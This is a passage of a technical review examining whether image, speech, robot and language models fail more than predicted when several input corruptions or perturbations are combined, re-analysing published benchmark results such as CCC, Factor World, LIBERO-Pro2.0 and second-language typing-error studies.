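$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_r^{(i)}, z_s^{(i)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{d}\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_r^{(i)}, z_d^{(k)})/\tau\big)},$$

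where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity of two representations and $\tau$ is a constant. The sum runs over all the other images in the batch, in every version. The penalty is small when the two versions resemble each other much more than they resemble other images.

The third kind uses modules. Mason and colleagues trained a network on clean images and froze it. For each corruption, they then added a small module between two layers and trained it to turn the representation of a corrupted image into that of the clean one. When an image has blur and inverted colours, the network runs the modules for both.

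All three kinds of network (ordinary, contrastive and modular) came close to their clean accuracy on the single corruptions they had trained on. The ordinary and contrastive networks stayed far above chance on pairs and did fairly well on combinations of three, but rarely beat chance on five or six. Every baseline predicts much better results than these, because the scores on single corruptions were so high. Lost detail explains only part of the fall. Inverting the colours and rotating by 90 degrees loses no information, yet neither the ordinary nor the contrastive networks matched their clean accuracy on that pair or any other. Contrastive training was only slightly better than ordinary training. The modular network had the highest average for every number of corruptions except pairs on faces, where it was narrowly behind.

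To find out why, Mason and colleagues measured how individual neurons respond. In their worked example, a neuron's response to its preferred class is 1.000 for clean images and almost as high with changed contrast (0.998) or blur (0.955), but it falls to 0.638 with both. On handwritten characters, networks whose neurons responded similarly to all the single corruptions were no more accurate on combinations. Accuracy was higher when neurons responded to a combination much as they did to one of the corruptions in it. On CIFAR-10, however, the ordinary network showed some link between similar responses to single corruptions and accuracy on combinations.

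A plausible explanation is that a single network can learn to recognise each corrupted version directly, without learning corrections that it could apply in sequence. A module, by contrast, has to produce something close to a clean representation, so the next module gets a more familiar input.

The modules also had an unfair advantage, because the tester told the network which corruptions were present. Their results varied a lot between training runs, mostly because the best position for a module is hard to choose. With a different random seed, the modules did much worse on some of the face tests. Mason and colleagues ran three seeds and based their main results on the one they considered "most pedagogical". They also tried repairing the image itself with a chain of networks, one per corruption. This method did poorly on two or three corruptions but often beat every other method when there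 were more, so modules inside the classifier may not be the best design.

### Pairs of corruptions that change over time

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists eight benchmark datasets, only one of which applies corruptions in pairs. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built that benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in *RDumb* to test classifiers that keep adjusting themselves while in use. Each image has two ImageNet-C corruptions, and one gradually gets stronger as the other gets weaker, as when fog turns to rain.

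Although CCC combines corruptions in pairs, its scores can't show whether two corruptions do more harm than one. Press and colleagues chose the severities so that a fixed ResNet-50 network would always score about 34%, 17% or 2%, depending on the version of the benchmark. When a second corruption is added, the first has to become milder to keep the score the same.

The measurements behind those choices are more useful for studying interactions. To find suitable severities, Press and colleagues ran the network on 5,000 images for every combination, or more than 463 million images. That is about 92,600 combinations, which matches 210 ordered pairs of the 15 corruptions with 21 severity levels for each corruption in a pair. The levels include zero, so the results cover every corruption alone as well as every pair. Anyone with the full results could check the independence prediction for each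 pair, although only for one old network.

The CCC benchmark exposed failures that a sequence of single corruptions had missed. A self-adjusting method called ETA scored 43.8% on the older sequence but 1.1% on the middle version of CCC, where the network without any adjustment scored 17.3%. CCC is also ten times as long and changes more smoothly, so the pairing of corruptions may have had little to do with ETA's low score. Restoring the original network every 1,000 steps was enough to reach 38.9%. Researchers still use CCC to test for such failures, for instance in *RDumb++* (2026) and *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026).

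### Stacked weather in driving scenes

Real photographs remove any doubt about whether a simulated combination is realistic, but photographs taken in different conditions are hard to match. Musat, Fursa and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-weather city*, tested an object detector on BDD100K images that they had sorted by weather, time of day and whether there were drops on the lens or windscreen. The detector had trained on overcast scenes from another dataset. Its scores are average precision out of 100, so the independence predictions are only rough guides.

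| Condition | Images | Score | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 100 | 29.2 | |
| Drops | 37 | 26.0 | |
| Night | 46 | 20.6 | |
| Night and drops | 14 | 7.8 | 18.3 |
| Wet | 70 | 22.1 | |
| Wet and drops | 68 | 17.6 | 19.7 |
| Snow | 63 | 25.0 | |
| Snow and drops | 12 | 39.4 | 22.2 |

The result for drops at night comes from 14 images, so it is weak evidence of the large harmful interaction it suggests. The detector scored higher on snow with drops than on overcast scenes, probably because the 12 images of snow with drops show easier scenes. On 204 images of snow with drops from a different dataset, the same detector scored 9.3. The wet scenes have the most images, but their shortfall is about two points, which differences between the streets could easily produce.

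A fairer comparison would use photographs of the same scene with and without drops. Musat and colleagues describe an earlier rig that could take them, a stereo camera with one lens kept clear and the other wet. Driving it by day and by night would give all four conditions, with matching views for the wet and clear lenses.

The main aim was to improve detectors. Image-generating networks turned overcast scenes into night, wet or snowy ones, and another network added drops. Training on generated images of night with drops raised the score for that condition from 7.8 to 16.9, and training on all seven generated conditions raised it to 26.3. For wet scenes with drops, training on that combination alone left the score almost unchanged at 17.1, while training on all seven raised it to 24.0. The larger set had more images as well as more variety, so the gain may not come from variety. It also included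 the stacked conditions, so the experiment can't show whether training on single conditions would have been enough.

### Choosing distortions that differ

A test that combines two kinds of noise may reveal little more than a test with one stronger noise. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, developed a way to find such pairs. For corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of a network: a standard one on clean images, $m_1$ on a mixture of clean images and images with $c_1$, and $m_2$ on the same mixture with $c_2$. The robustness $R_c^m$ of network $m$ is its accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

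$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the gain in robustness from training on the other corruption, divided by the gain from training on the corruption being tested. Suppose the standard network has a robustness of 0.4 to shot noise. If training on shot noise raises this to 0.9 and training on Gaussian noise raises it to 0.8, the fraction is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A score of 1 means the two kinds of training are interchangeable, and 0 means neither helps with the other corruption.

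Among the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, the three kinds of noise overlap strongly. The corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlap with one another, and three of TESTNAV's four image perturbations are of this type. A plain border around the picture and a plain square covering part of it overlapped with none of the 15. The training method DeepAugment lowered the average corruption error by 22 points on the eight corruptions with the most overlap and by 10 points on the other seven, but raised it by 7 points for the border and 9 for the square.

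Those eight corruptions form 28 of the 105 possible pairs in ImageNet-C. A tester with a limited budget could pick one of the eight to represent the group, which leaves eight factors and cuts the total from 105 pairs to 28, and then add a factor such as the covering square. This only helps decide what to run first. The overlap score measures whether training on one corruption helps with another, and Laugros and colleagues did not stack corruptions, so two corruptions with no overlap may also not interact.

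A network that does well on a combination of distortions may have trained on something similar, and could still fail on a combination of unfamiliar ones. Several training methods apply random image changes in combination, and *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found that these can imitate a test corruption. Overlaid, shifted copies of an image look like motion blur, for example, and networks trained on such images handled motion blur better without having seen it in training. For 12 of 15 corruptions, a measure of how closely the training changes resembled the corruption was a good guide to the error rate.

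### Current vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. *Response Wide Shut?*, a 2025 study of their basic abilities, describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets contain many imperfect pictures. Noise, blur and snow affect them more. Large benchmarks still test corruptions one at a time. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), for example, tests 11 models in 133 settings, made up of 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven other changes.

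*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 18 systems, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 812 questions that require reading text or diagrams in an image. A pilot with six models compared 18 distortions at similar levels of visible change. Glass blur reduced accuracy by an average of 44.5% relative to clean images, while fog reduced it by 4.0% and frost by 2.0%. The full test used five distortions. Accuracy fell most on charts, tables and geometry, where the average system kept 68% of its clean accuracy under its most damaging distortion, compared with 83% on documents and similar images.

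They also ran a small trial with three distortions at once, on one model at one severity. Most combinations reduced accuracy by about as much as the three separate losses added together, or less. This is weaker evidence against interactions than it sounds, because the separate losses can add up to more than a model can lose. In the pilot, the average losses from glass blur, elastic stretching and motion blur add up to 105% of clean accuracy. If the three acted independently, the expected loss would be 73%, so a combined loss of 85% would be smaller than the sum but still worse than independence predicts.

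Accuracy can also hide damage from a single distortion. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models under 19 corruptions and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, partly through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones. In other cases a model kept its answer but gave it less support relative to the alternatives. A second distortion might change that answer, but these experiments did not add one. The strongest evidence for recent models still comes from Wan and Wang's image-and-text tests, in which the models failed many questions only when perturbations were combined.

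### Applying the same test to speech

The same four-condition test works for sound, though results for images don't show how much accuracy a speech recogniser loses in a noisy room with an echo. The tester needs the same sentences with neither noise nor echo, with noise only, with echo only and with both. The usual score, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100%, so the independence formula needs a different score, such as the share of sentences that the recogniser gets completely right.

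The noise also has to be equally strong with and without echo. Echo makes a voice louder overall, so a tester who sets the noise level relative to the echoing voice will add more noise than in the test without echo, and the combination will look worse than it should. A room also reflects the noise, so a realistic simulation applies echo to the voice and the noise separately, according to where each source is, before mixing them.

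Accents are harder to test because a tester can't simply add one to a recording. Recordings with different accents usually come from different speakers, who may also differ in speed or clarity. The tester can still add identical noise to every recording and compare how much accuracy each accent group loses, using enough speakers per group to average out individual differences. With overlapping talkers, the instructions must specify whose words to transcribe. Otherwise the second voice changes the correct answer, and the test no longer measures robustness.

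## Do robot policies that survive each change survive them together?

Robot policies usually do worse under several changes at once than under the most harmful of those changes alone, and in some tests they also do worse than they would if the changes acted independently. Studies disagree about how much worse. Xie and colleagues found that most pairs of changes do not compound, while Fei and colleagues found that all the pairs they tested do. Sawada and Kasahara found nearly equal numbers of emergent failures and compensated successes for some policies, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports combinations that cut success rates from about 70% or more to about 12%. The studies used different baselines, policies and strengths of perturbation, and the largest drops may be due to faulty tests.

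Three of the four studies use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The tasks are divided into four groups of ten (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and each task has 50 standard starting states. Several policies now succeed on more than 95% of unaltered LIBERO runs, so researchers compare them on altered versions. New benchmarks still tend to alter one thing at a time. For example, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 perturbations separately.

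### Pairs that are no harder than their harder member

Xie and colleagues studied policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. In their real-robot tests, the policy had to pick up a named object, such as a drinks can, from a cabinet top. It had learned this and other skills from more than 115,000 human demonstrations. The researchers shone coloured lamps on the scene, covered the cabinet top or the wall behind it with patterned paper, swapped the surrounding objects (distractors), or turned the robot's head to change the camera angle. They also tried two pairs of changes. The last column shows the independence baseline calculated from their scores.

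| Condition | Success | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 91.7% | |
| New background | 88.9% | |
| New lighting | 83.3% | |
| New distractors | 80.6% | |
| New table texture | 52.8% | |
| New camera angle | 45.8% | |
| New table texture and background | 55.6% | 51% |
| New table texture and distractors | 50.0% | 46% |

Neither pair looks harder than a new table texture alone. The policy attempted 12 trials with each of three new table textures, so 52.8% is 19 successes out of 36. The scores for the two pairs match 20 and 18 successes out of 36. If the changes affected the policy independently, we would expect about 18 and 17. There are too few trials to show whether a new background adds no harm on top of a new table texture or adds the same small harm as it does alone.

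Xie and colleagues also tested pairs of factors in simulation, using Factor World, a benchmark they built with 19 tasks and 11 factors. The pair tests covered three tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins, and opening a door) and seven factors (lighting, distractors, camera position, table position, and the textures of the object, the table and the background). For each task, they trained five policies from different random seeds.

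Of the 21 possible pairs of factors, 16 had a success rate within 6% of the rate under the harder factor alone. At least two of the other five, distractors with a new object texture and distractors with new lighting, had a higher success rate than the harder factor alone. So at most three pairs had a success rate more than 6% below that of the harder factor alone.

If a second change adds no harm, the result is better than independence predicts. But a 6% margin is wide enough to include the harm that independence predicts from a mild change. For example, if the milder change alone lowers success from 90% to 86%, it removes 4.4% of the successes, so independence predicts that the pair will score 4.4% lower than the harder change alone. A pair that matched this prediction would fall within the margin and count as not compounding.

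A few mild factors could account for most of the 16 pairs in this way. Of the 21 possible pairs of the seven factors, 15 include at least one of the three mildest. If each of those three removed less than 6% of successes, independence alone would put all 15 pairs within the margin. Backgrounds, distractors and lighting were the easier factors overall. The hardest single factor lowered success by about 40 percentage points when demonstrations came from only five training environments, but no factor lowered it by as much as 10 points when they came from 100. The finding is therefore good evidence that combining two factors seldom did much extra harm to these policies, but weaker evidence that it did less harm than independence predicts.

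The training may also have helped. Each training environment had its own value for every factor, so the policies learned from scenes in which lighting, textures and positions varied together. The test combined new values of the same factors.

### Pairs that do more harm than independence predicts

Fei and colleagues ran a much larger test of pairs on one policy, OpenVLA-OFT. It is a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran each single perturbation and each pair 2,000 times. The perturbations were:

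- extra or moved objects (layout)
- new textures for the surroundings
- different lighting
- a different camera viewpoint
- a different starting pose for the arm
- image noise, which here includes blur and fog

The study left out reworded instructions because the policy seemed to make little use of the instruction, so a high score under rewording could be misleading.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of unaltered runs. Applied one at a time, the perturbations lowered this to 85.8%, 82.1% (lighting), 71.8% (layout), 71.5% (noise), 57.3% (camera) and 39.1% (starting pose). The table compares the success rate under each pair with the rate under the harder of the two alone, and with the rate expected from these scores if the two act independently.

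| Pair | Harder member alone | Independence prediction | Observed | Points below independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, camera | 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% | 12.9 |
| Background, noise | 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% | 12.1 |
| Lighting, camera | 57.3% | 48.4% | 39.7% | 8.8 |
| Layout, noise | 71.5% | 52.8% | 44.6% | 8.3 |
| Starting pose, noise | 39.1% | 28.8% | 22.2% | 6.6 |
| Lighting, noise | 71.5% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
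| Layout, camera | 57.3% | 42.3% | 36.0% | 6.4 |
| Layout, background | 71.8% | 63.4% | 57.0% | 6.4 |
| Camera, noise | 57.3% | 42.2% | 36.7% | 5.5 |
| Background, lighting | 82.1% | 72.5% | 67.1% | 5.4 |
| Background, starting pose | 39.1% | 34.5% | 30.0% | 4.6 |
| Layout, starting pose | 39.1% | 28.9% | 24.4% | 4.5 |
| Camera, starting pose | 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% | 4.0 |
| Layout, lighting | 71.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 3.5 |
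| Lighting, starting pose | 39.1% | 33.1% | 29.7% | 3.4 |

Scores under every pair of changes were 9 to 27 points lower than under the harder change alone, and 3 to 13 points lower than predicted if the two changes acted independently. New background textures did the least harm alone, yet they were part of both pairs with the largest shortfalls. A tester who left them out of the combined tests because of the good score on their own would have missed both shortfalls.

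Fei and colleagues' chi-square tests found no significant departure from independence for three pairs, which combined lighting with layout, background or starting pose. As explained earlier, those tests are too conservative because they leave out the failed runs. A test that includes the failures gives p-values of about 0.03 for lighting with layout, 0.02 with starting pose, and less than 0.001 with background. These values assume that the 2,000 runs in each condition are independent, but they probably aren't fully independent because LIBERO has only 40 tasks. The results for layout and starting pose are therefore borderline.

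Every pair compounds relative to the independence baseline, but that conclusion also depends on the scale. When the losses are added in percentage points, seven pairs did worse than predicted and eight did better. For the camera and starting pose together, that prediction is slightly below zero, so no result could have been worse. On the log-odds scale, all 15 pairs did better than predicted. For example, the log-odds prediction for background with camera is about 19%, half the observed 37.7%.

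OpenVLA-OFT had learned from standard LIBERO demonstrations, which didn't include these variations. Fei and colleagues also trained a version on more than 20,000 demonstrations from altered scenes, with separate sets for different kinds of change. This version scored 92.8% under new camera viewpoints, compared with 55.6% for the model without this training. But they tested pairs of changes only on the original OpenVLA-OFT, so it isn't clear whether the extra training also reduced the interactions between changes.

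### The same cases under six changes at once

Sawada and Kasahara tested six policies, ranging from fewer than a million parameters to 7.5 billion, using the matched evaluation described earlier (400 cases and six perturbations) at three levels of severity. The middle and strongest levels are two and four times as strong as the mildest. At the strongest level, a camera change confined to one setting could swing the camera 28 degrees around the scene or change its distance by 51 centimetres. Rewordings have no measured strength, but each higher level changes more of the sentence.

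The table shows five of the 18 combinations of policy and level. The net effect is $I$, as defined earlier, and is negative when emergent failures outnumber compensated successes.

| Policy and level | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Cases that changed | Net effect | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.50% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 points | No |
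| UniVLA, mildest | 16.50% | 12.50% | 29.00% | −4.00 points | No |
| VLA-JEPA, mildest | 9.75% | 8.75% | 18.50% | −1.00 point | No |
| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.50% | −11.00 points | Yes |
| π0.5, middle | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.50% | −7.00 points | Yes |

For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle level, 54 cases passed every run with a single change but failed the run that combined the changes, while 55 did the opposite. VLA-JEPA at the middle level had the largest share of changed cases in the study, at 34.5%.

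#### Three quarters of VLA-JEPA's combined failures

Sawada and Kasahara also highlight VLA-JEPA's result at the mildest level, where 75% of the combined failures were emergent. This sounds like strong evidence that the combination created new problems. Converting their rates to numbers of cases gives a different picture:

| | Passed the combined run | Failed the combined run |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all six single runs | 313 | 39 |
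| Failed at least one single run | 35 | 13 |

Of the 52 combined failures, 39 (75%) were on cases that had passed every run with a single change. This share is high mostly because few cases failed those mild tests. Of the 400 cases, 352 (88%) passed them all, so if the combined failures had been spread randomly across cases, about 88% would have been on cases with no earlier failure. The actual share is lower because cases that had failed a single-change run were more likely to fail the combined run (27%, compared with 11% for the rest).

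The 35 compensated successes are also easier to explain by chance than by compensation. VLA-JEPA fails 2.4% of unaltered runs. If those failures were random, six unaltered runs would include at least one failure in about 14% of cases. The six single-perturbation runs included at least one failure in 12% of cases, so chance could account for all 35 successes.

VLA-JEPA's success rate fell from 97.6% without perturbations to 87.0% with all six combined. But the share of emergent failures does not show whether the perturbations interacted or each did a little harm separately.

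#### Whether the reruns rule out chance

In the reruns described earlier, π0.5's emergent failures at the middle level fell from 20.25% to 18.50% of cases, and its compensated successes rose from 13.25% to 15.50%. Sawada and Kasahara take such small changes as evidence that the two rates are stable. They note that the net effect is less stable, and here it shrank from −7 to −3 percentage points.

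Stable rates don't rule out chance, because different cases could be failing each time. Sawada and Kasahara released the outcome of each run, so if the files include the reruns, anyone could check whether the same cases changed outcome both times.

OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA were not rerun, so checking their changed cases would take new runs with small, irrelevant changes to the scene.

In the five policies that Sawada and Kasahara plotted, different perturbations tended to cause failures on the same cases, at all three levels. This result is harder to attribute to chance. Purely random failures would not cluster like this, so some cases must be harder than others.

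VLA-JEPA's clearly negative net effect at the middle level, −11 points, suggests that the combination did extra harm. As explained earlier, random failures push the net effect up. Even if each perturbation did its usual harm independently within every case, the expected net effect would be zero or positive. VLA-JEPA's imbalance at this level also persisted in the rerun. OpenVLA-OFT's net effect of zero leaves the question open.

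SmolVLA had a net effect of +5.5 points at the middle level, but it also fails about 24% of unaltered runs. Those ordinary failures could explain the effect, which was no longer clear in the rerun. PredVLA nearly always fails when the instruction is reworded, so its success rate under the combined changes was 1.2% or lower at every level, which left almost no room to detect extra harm.

### Combinations that collapse to about one task in eight

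*LIBERO-Pro2.0* has 42 kinds of perturbation. Twenty-two are in place before a run starts, such as a new camera angle, and 20 happen during the run, such as moving the target as the arm approaches. The main results cover 17 policies on eight tasks, two from each LIBERO group. The paper also tests five of these policies on ten pairs and ten three-way combinations of perturbations. The score for each combination is consistent with 240 runs, or 30 per task.

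The most striking falls in success involve S09, a perturbation that changes the shape of an object or container and how the two must fit together. Alone, it leaves success at 70–88%. The researchers combined it with a new object colour or texture (S13), with a timing fault that puts the arm and gripper out of step (D13), and with both that fault and a new table texture (S22).

| Perturbation | Anchor-Align | Cosmos Policy | FastWAM | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
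|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S09 alone | 72.5% | 87.5% | 80.3% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| S13 alone | 86.7% | 99.2% | 91.2% | 94.2% | 92.5% |
| D13 alone | 79.6% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 69.6% | 83.8% |
| S22 alone | 87.9% | 96.7% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| S09 and S13 | 10.0% | 12.9% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| S09 and D13 | 11.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| S09, S22 and D13 | 11.7% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 12.9% |

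*LIBERO-Pro2.0* treats these results as its key evidence that robustness to single changes does not carry over to combinations. If the results are right, a new colour can make a policy fail almost every time at a task it usually completes. But there are several reasons to doubt the tests.

#### The pattern of the scores

Each of the eight tasks contributes 12.5% of the total, so a policy that almost always completes one task and never completes the others will score close to 12.5%. All 15 combined scores are between 9.2% and 12.9%, which would be largely consistent with the combined scene being impossible in seven of the tasks. But a score of 12.9% is 31 successes, one more than a single task can supply, so at least one other task was possible on at least one run.

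Real weaknesses would probably produce scores that vary more between policies. When a similar-looking distractor was present and the target moved during the run, the same five policies scored anywhere from 7.9% to 56.3%. Oddly, the second perturbation also hardly matters. A change of colour and a gripper timing fault should cause different problems, yet both lead to the same score. This suggests that the cause is S09 or how the test software applies it in combinations.

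The drop is also unusually large. For S09 with a new object colour or texture, success rates would be about 67% to 89% if the effects were independent. The observed rates are 55 to 76 percentage points lower, while the largest shortfall Fei and colleagues found in their 15 pairs was 13 points.

#### Results that improve when a problem is added

In some other combinations, policies succeed more often than they do under one of the changes alone. In D03, something occupies or blocks the place where the robot should put the object, and the five policies succeed in about a fifth of runs. When the arm also gets a sudden jolt (D03 with D19), success rises to 60–81%.

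The jolt is unlikely to have caused such a large rise, though it might occasionally free a stuck arm. Under D03 alone, Cosmos Policy never succeeded on the two Object tasks, which make up a quarter of the runs. If it had still failed every one of those runs under the combined changes, it could have scored at most 75%. It scored 80.8%, so for the jolt to explain the rise, it would have had to make the policy succeed on tasks it had always failed under D03.

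Similarly, OpenVLA-OFT scores 38.3% when only the camera moves during a run, but 81.3% when the scene also has a similar-looking distractor and a new table texture.

The combined tests may have used different versions of some perturbations than the single tests did, which would explain both the collapses and the improvements. Results for another policy, LingBot-VA, fit this explanation, because its scores under S09 alone and D03 alone resemble the other policies' combined scores. LingBot-VA succeeds on 98.5% of unaltered runs but only 12.1% under S09, with no successes outside the Goal tasks, while every other policy scores above 50%. Under D03, it scores about 97% and succeeds on every run of the Object tasks, where the other 16 policies never succeed.

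A third perturbation, D18, which takes the object from the gripper during a run and places it somewhere within reach, fits as well. π0.5 recovers in about 65% of these runs, but in only 17.5% when the instruction is also restated, even though restating it alone does almost no harm. LingBot-VA recovers in about 1% of runs under D18 alone. All three patterns would make sense if LingBot-VA's single tests and the combined tests used one version of S09, D03 and D18, and the other policies' single tests used another.

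This is an inference from the scores, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not describe two versions. LingBot-VA also differs from most of the other policies because it learns to predict how a scene will change, which could give it unusual strengths and weaknesses.

#### Whether anyone checked the combined scenes

The researchers checked that each task was still physically possible after a single perturbation. In each of six rounds of review, they ran π0.5 twice on every altered task and watched the videos. Applying 42 perturbations to each of 40 tasks gives 1,680 altered tasks, and the reviews covered the 1,648 that remained after the invalid ones were removed, so they did not include any combinations. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes no similar check for the combined scenes.

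The omission matters because a container might still be wide enough for an object after either one changes shape, but not after both do. The researchers could test this by publishing the combined scores for each task and rerunning S09 alone with the software from the combined tests. They could also have a person steer the arm through all eight scenes. Until someone runs these checks, the scores of 9–13% are weak evidence about the policies.

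#### Combinations with less dramatic results

Other three-way combinations lowered success far less. Success was 75–87% when the object's appearance, the table texture and the lighting all changed, and 73–87% when extra clutter, a robot calibration error and distractors that moved during the run were combined.

The pairs most like those Fei and colleagues tested are the four in which both changes are in place from the start. One of these includes S09, and another includes a camera change under which three of the policies score zero even without a second change. That leaves degraded images with a reworded instruction, and a resized target with a new table texture. All ten scores, two for each policy, are 1 to 10 points below the independence prediction. With 240 runs per condition, most of these differences are too small to be convincing individually, but all ten are in the same direction.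 If the researchers applied these four perturbations consistently, the results agree fairly well with those of Fei and colleagues.

The combination on which all five policies scored zero is less informative than it looks, because it includes the same camera change. That change alone reduces three of the policies to zero, so adding other changes could not lower their scores.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

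The choice of baseline does not explain the disagreement between Xie and colleagues and Fei and colleagues. On Xie and colleagues' measure, OpenVLA-OFT scored between 18% and 51% lower on each of the 15 pairs in the later study than on the harder of the two changes alone. None of the pairs was within the 6% margin, so OpenVLA-OFT handled pairs less well than the Factor World policies did.

Severity explains part of the difference. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, even the mildest perturbation removed about 12% of successes, so every pair would have fallen outside the margin even if the perturbations had acted independently. Some of the Factor World changes were probably much milder for the policies tested on them. But severity doesn't explain why OpenVLA-OFT fell a further 3 to 13 points below the level expected under independence.

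Training may explain the rest. The Factor World policies learned from scenes in which every factor varied at once, whereas OpenVLA-OFT learned from standard scenes. In the image experiments described earlier, a classifier trained on combinations of distortions also came close to the independence prediction, while classifiers without that training fell well below it. The robot studies can't confirm this, because they also differ in tasks, model size and type of perturbation. A direct test would be to train two copies of one policy on the same number of demonstrations, one with changes applied separately and the other with changes combined, and compare them on new pairs of changes.

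The results for OpenVLA-OFT also seem to conflict between studies. In one, it did worse than independence predicts on every pair of perturbations, while Sawada and Kasahara found almost no net effect from combining six at the middle level. But their test is easier to pass, because they compare the policy's performance under the combination with its performance across six separate runs, and each run gives it another chance to fail for reasons unrelated to the perturbations.

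A net effect of zero is compatible with the moderate shortfalls that Fei and colleagues measured. Suppose the six single-perturbation success rates multiply to 50%, but 55% of cases survive all six runs because some cases fail more than one. If the combined success rate is also 55%, the net effect is zero. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on 96.7% of unaltered runs, so the correction for clean success described earlier raises the independence prediction from 50% to about 59%. The combined success rate would then be about 4 points below the prediction.

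## Do language models and tool-using agents fail when several input problems coincide?

Language models usually score lower with two input problems than with either one alone, but in the best-matched text experiments the extra loss is close to what the separate losses predict. Larger shortfalls appear when a tool-using agent faces a confusing request or set of tools and then misleading tool output, although some of those tests may have no fair answer.

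A text perturbation changes how a request is written without changing the correct answer. For the question "A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. How many pens is that?", a tester can add typing errors, rephrase it, insert a sentence about when the shop opened, change the layout, place the question inside a long document, or rewrite it in another language or dialect. A typing error that turns 12 into 21 doesn't count as a perturbation because it changes the answer. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets severity by the share of words affected, from 5% to 30%, and also inserts spoken fillers such as "um". Many of these edits reduce accuracy only slightly when used alone. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates them, reports average accuracy losses of 2.3 percentage points from realistic typing errors and 0.3 from extra spaces.

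An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a calendar or a database. It can also receive an ambiguous request, a tool whose name or description has changed, or a tool reply that is incomplete or outdated.

### Typing errors in second-language English

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the four-condition test on six benchmarks and four models in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. One change was to rewrite each prompt in the style of someone writing English as a second language, for example by dropping articles or reordering words. They used eight styles, each modelled on a first language such as Arabic or French. The other change was to add typing errors, at three rates. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the highest typing-error rate. The second-language scores are averages over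 the eight styles, and the last two columns show the results of applying the baselines to the published scores.

| Model | Clean | Second-language style | Typing errors | Both | Additive prediction | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 77.2% | 91.0% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 75.4% | 88.9% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2% | 65.7% | 68.1% | 47.3% | 46.6% | 51.3% |
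| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.9% | 57.5% | 58.1% | 40.8% | 38.7% | 43.4% |

Every model scored 2 to 4 points below the independence prediction, as did all 32 pairings of a model with a style. The additive prediction was within about 2 points each time, so Liu and colleagues call the result approximately additive. On the log-odds scale, all four models did better than predicted. At the lowest typing-error rate, adding typing errors to a style change made little difference. GPT-5.2 averaged 76.6% with both changes and 77.2% with the style alone.

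Many of these prompts were probably not fair tests. Two raters compared 360 rewritten prompts with the originals, and a third settled their disagreements. Only 60% to 73% of the rewritten prompts, depending on the style, kept both the meaning and the information needed for the task, as did 63% of prompts with the highest rate of typing errors. Some of the 20-point loss from the rewriting could therefore come from questions that no longer had the same answer. Typing errors can't further lower the score on a question that the rewriting has already made unanswerable, so such questions alone would not push the combined score below what independent effects would predict. But typing errors may also remove the information needed to understand a sentence that the rewriting had only partly garbled. That would look like an interaction even if no reader could have solved the problem.

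Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LLaMA-3-8B lost about 11 points less than the sum of its two separate losses, while the other three models were within about a point of the sum. On AlpacaFarm, where an automated judge compares each answer with a reference answer, all four models lost more than the sum, by 1.8 points on average. At the highest typing-error rate, LLaMA-3-8B lost 9.6 and 11.5 points from each problem alone and 24.4 from both together. However, people agreed with the automated judge on only 69 of 96 comparisons, so an excess of two or three points is weak evidence.

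### Distracting text

Experiments with distracting text are harder to interpret. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on GSM8K problems with harmless background detail, an odd instruction (such as putting a colour before every adjective), or both. Four models lost more accuracy under both changes than expected from their separate losses, eight lost less, and one lost the expected amount. Command R+ lost about 11 points under each change and 41 under both, while Mixtral 8x22B lost 18 points under one, 21 under the other and 21 under both.

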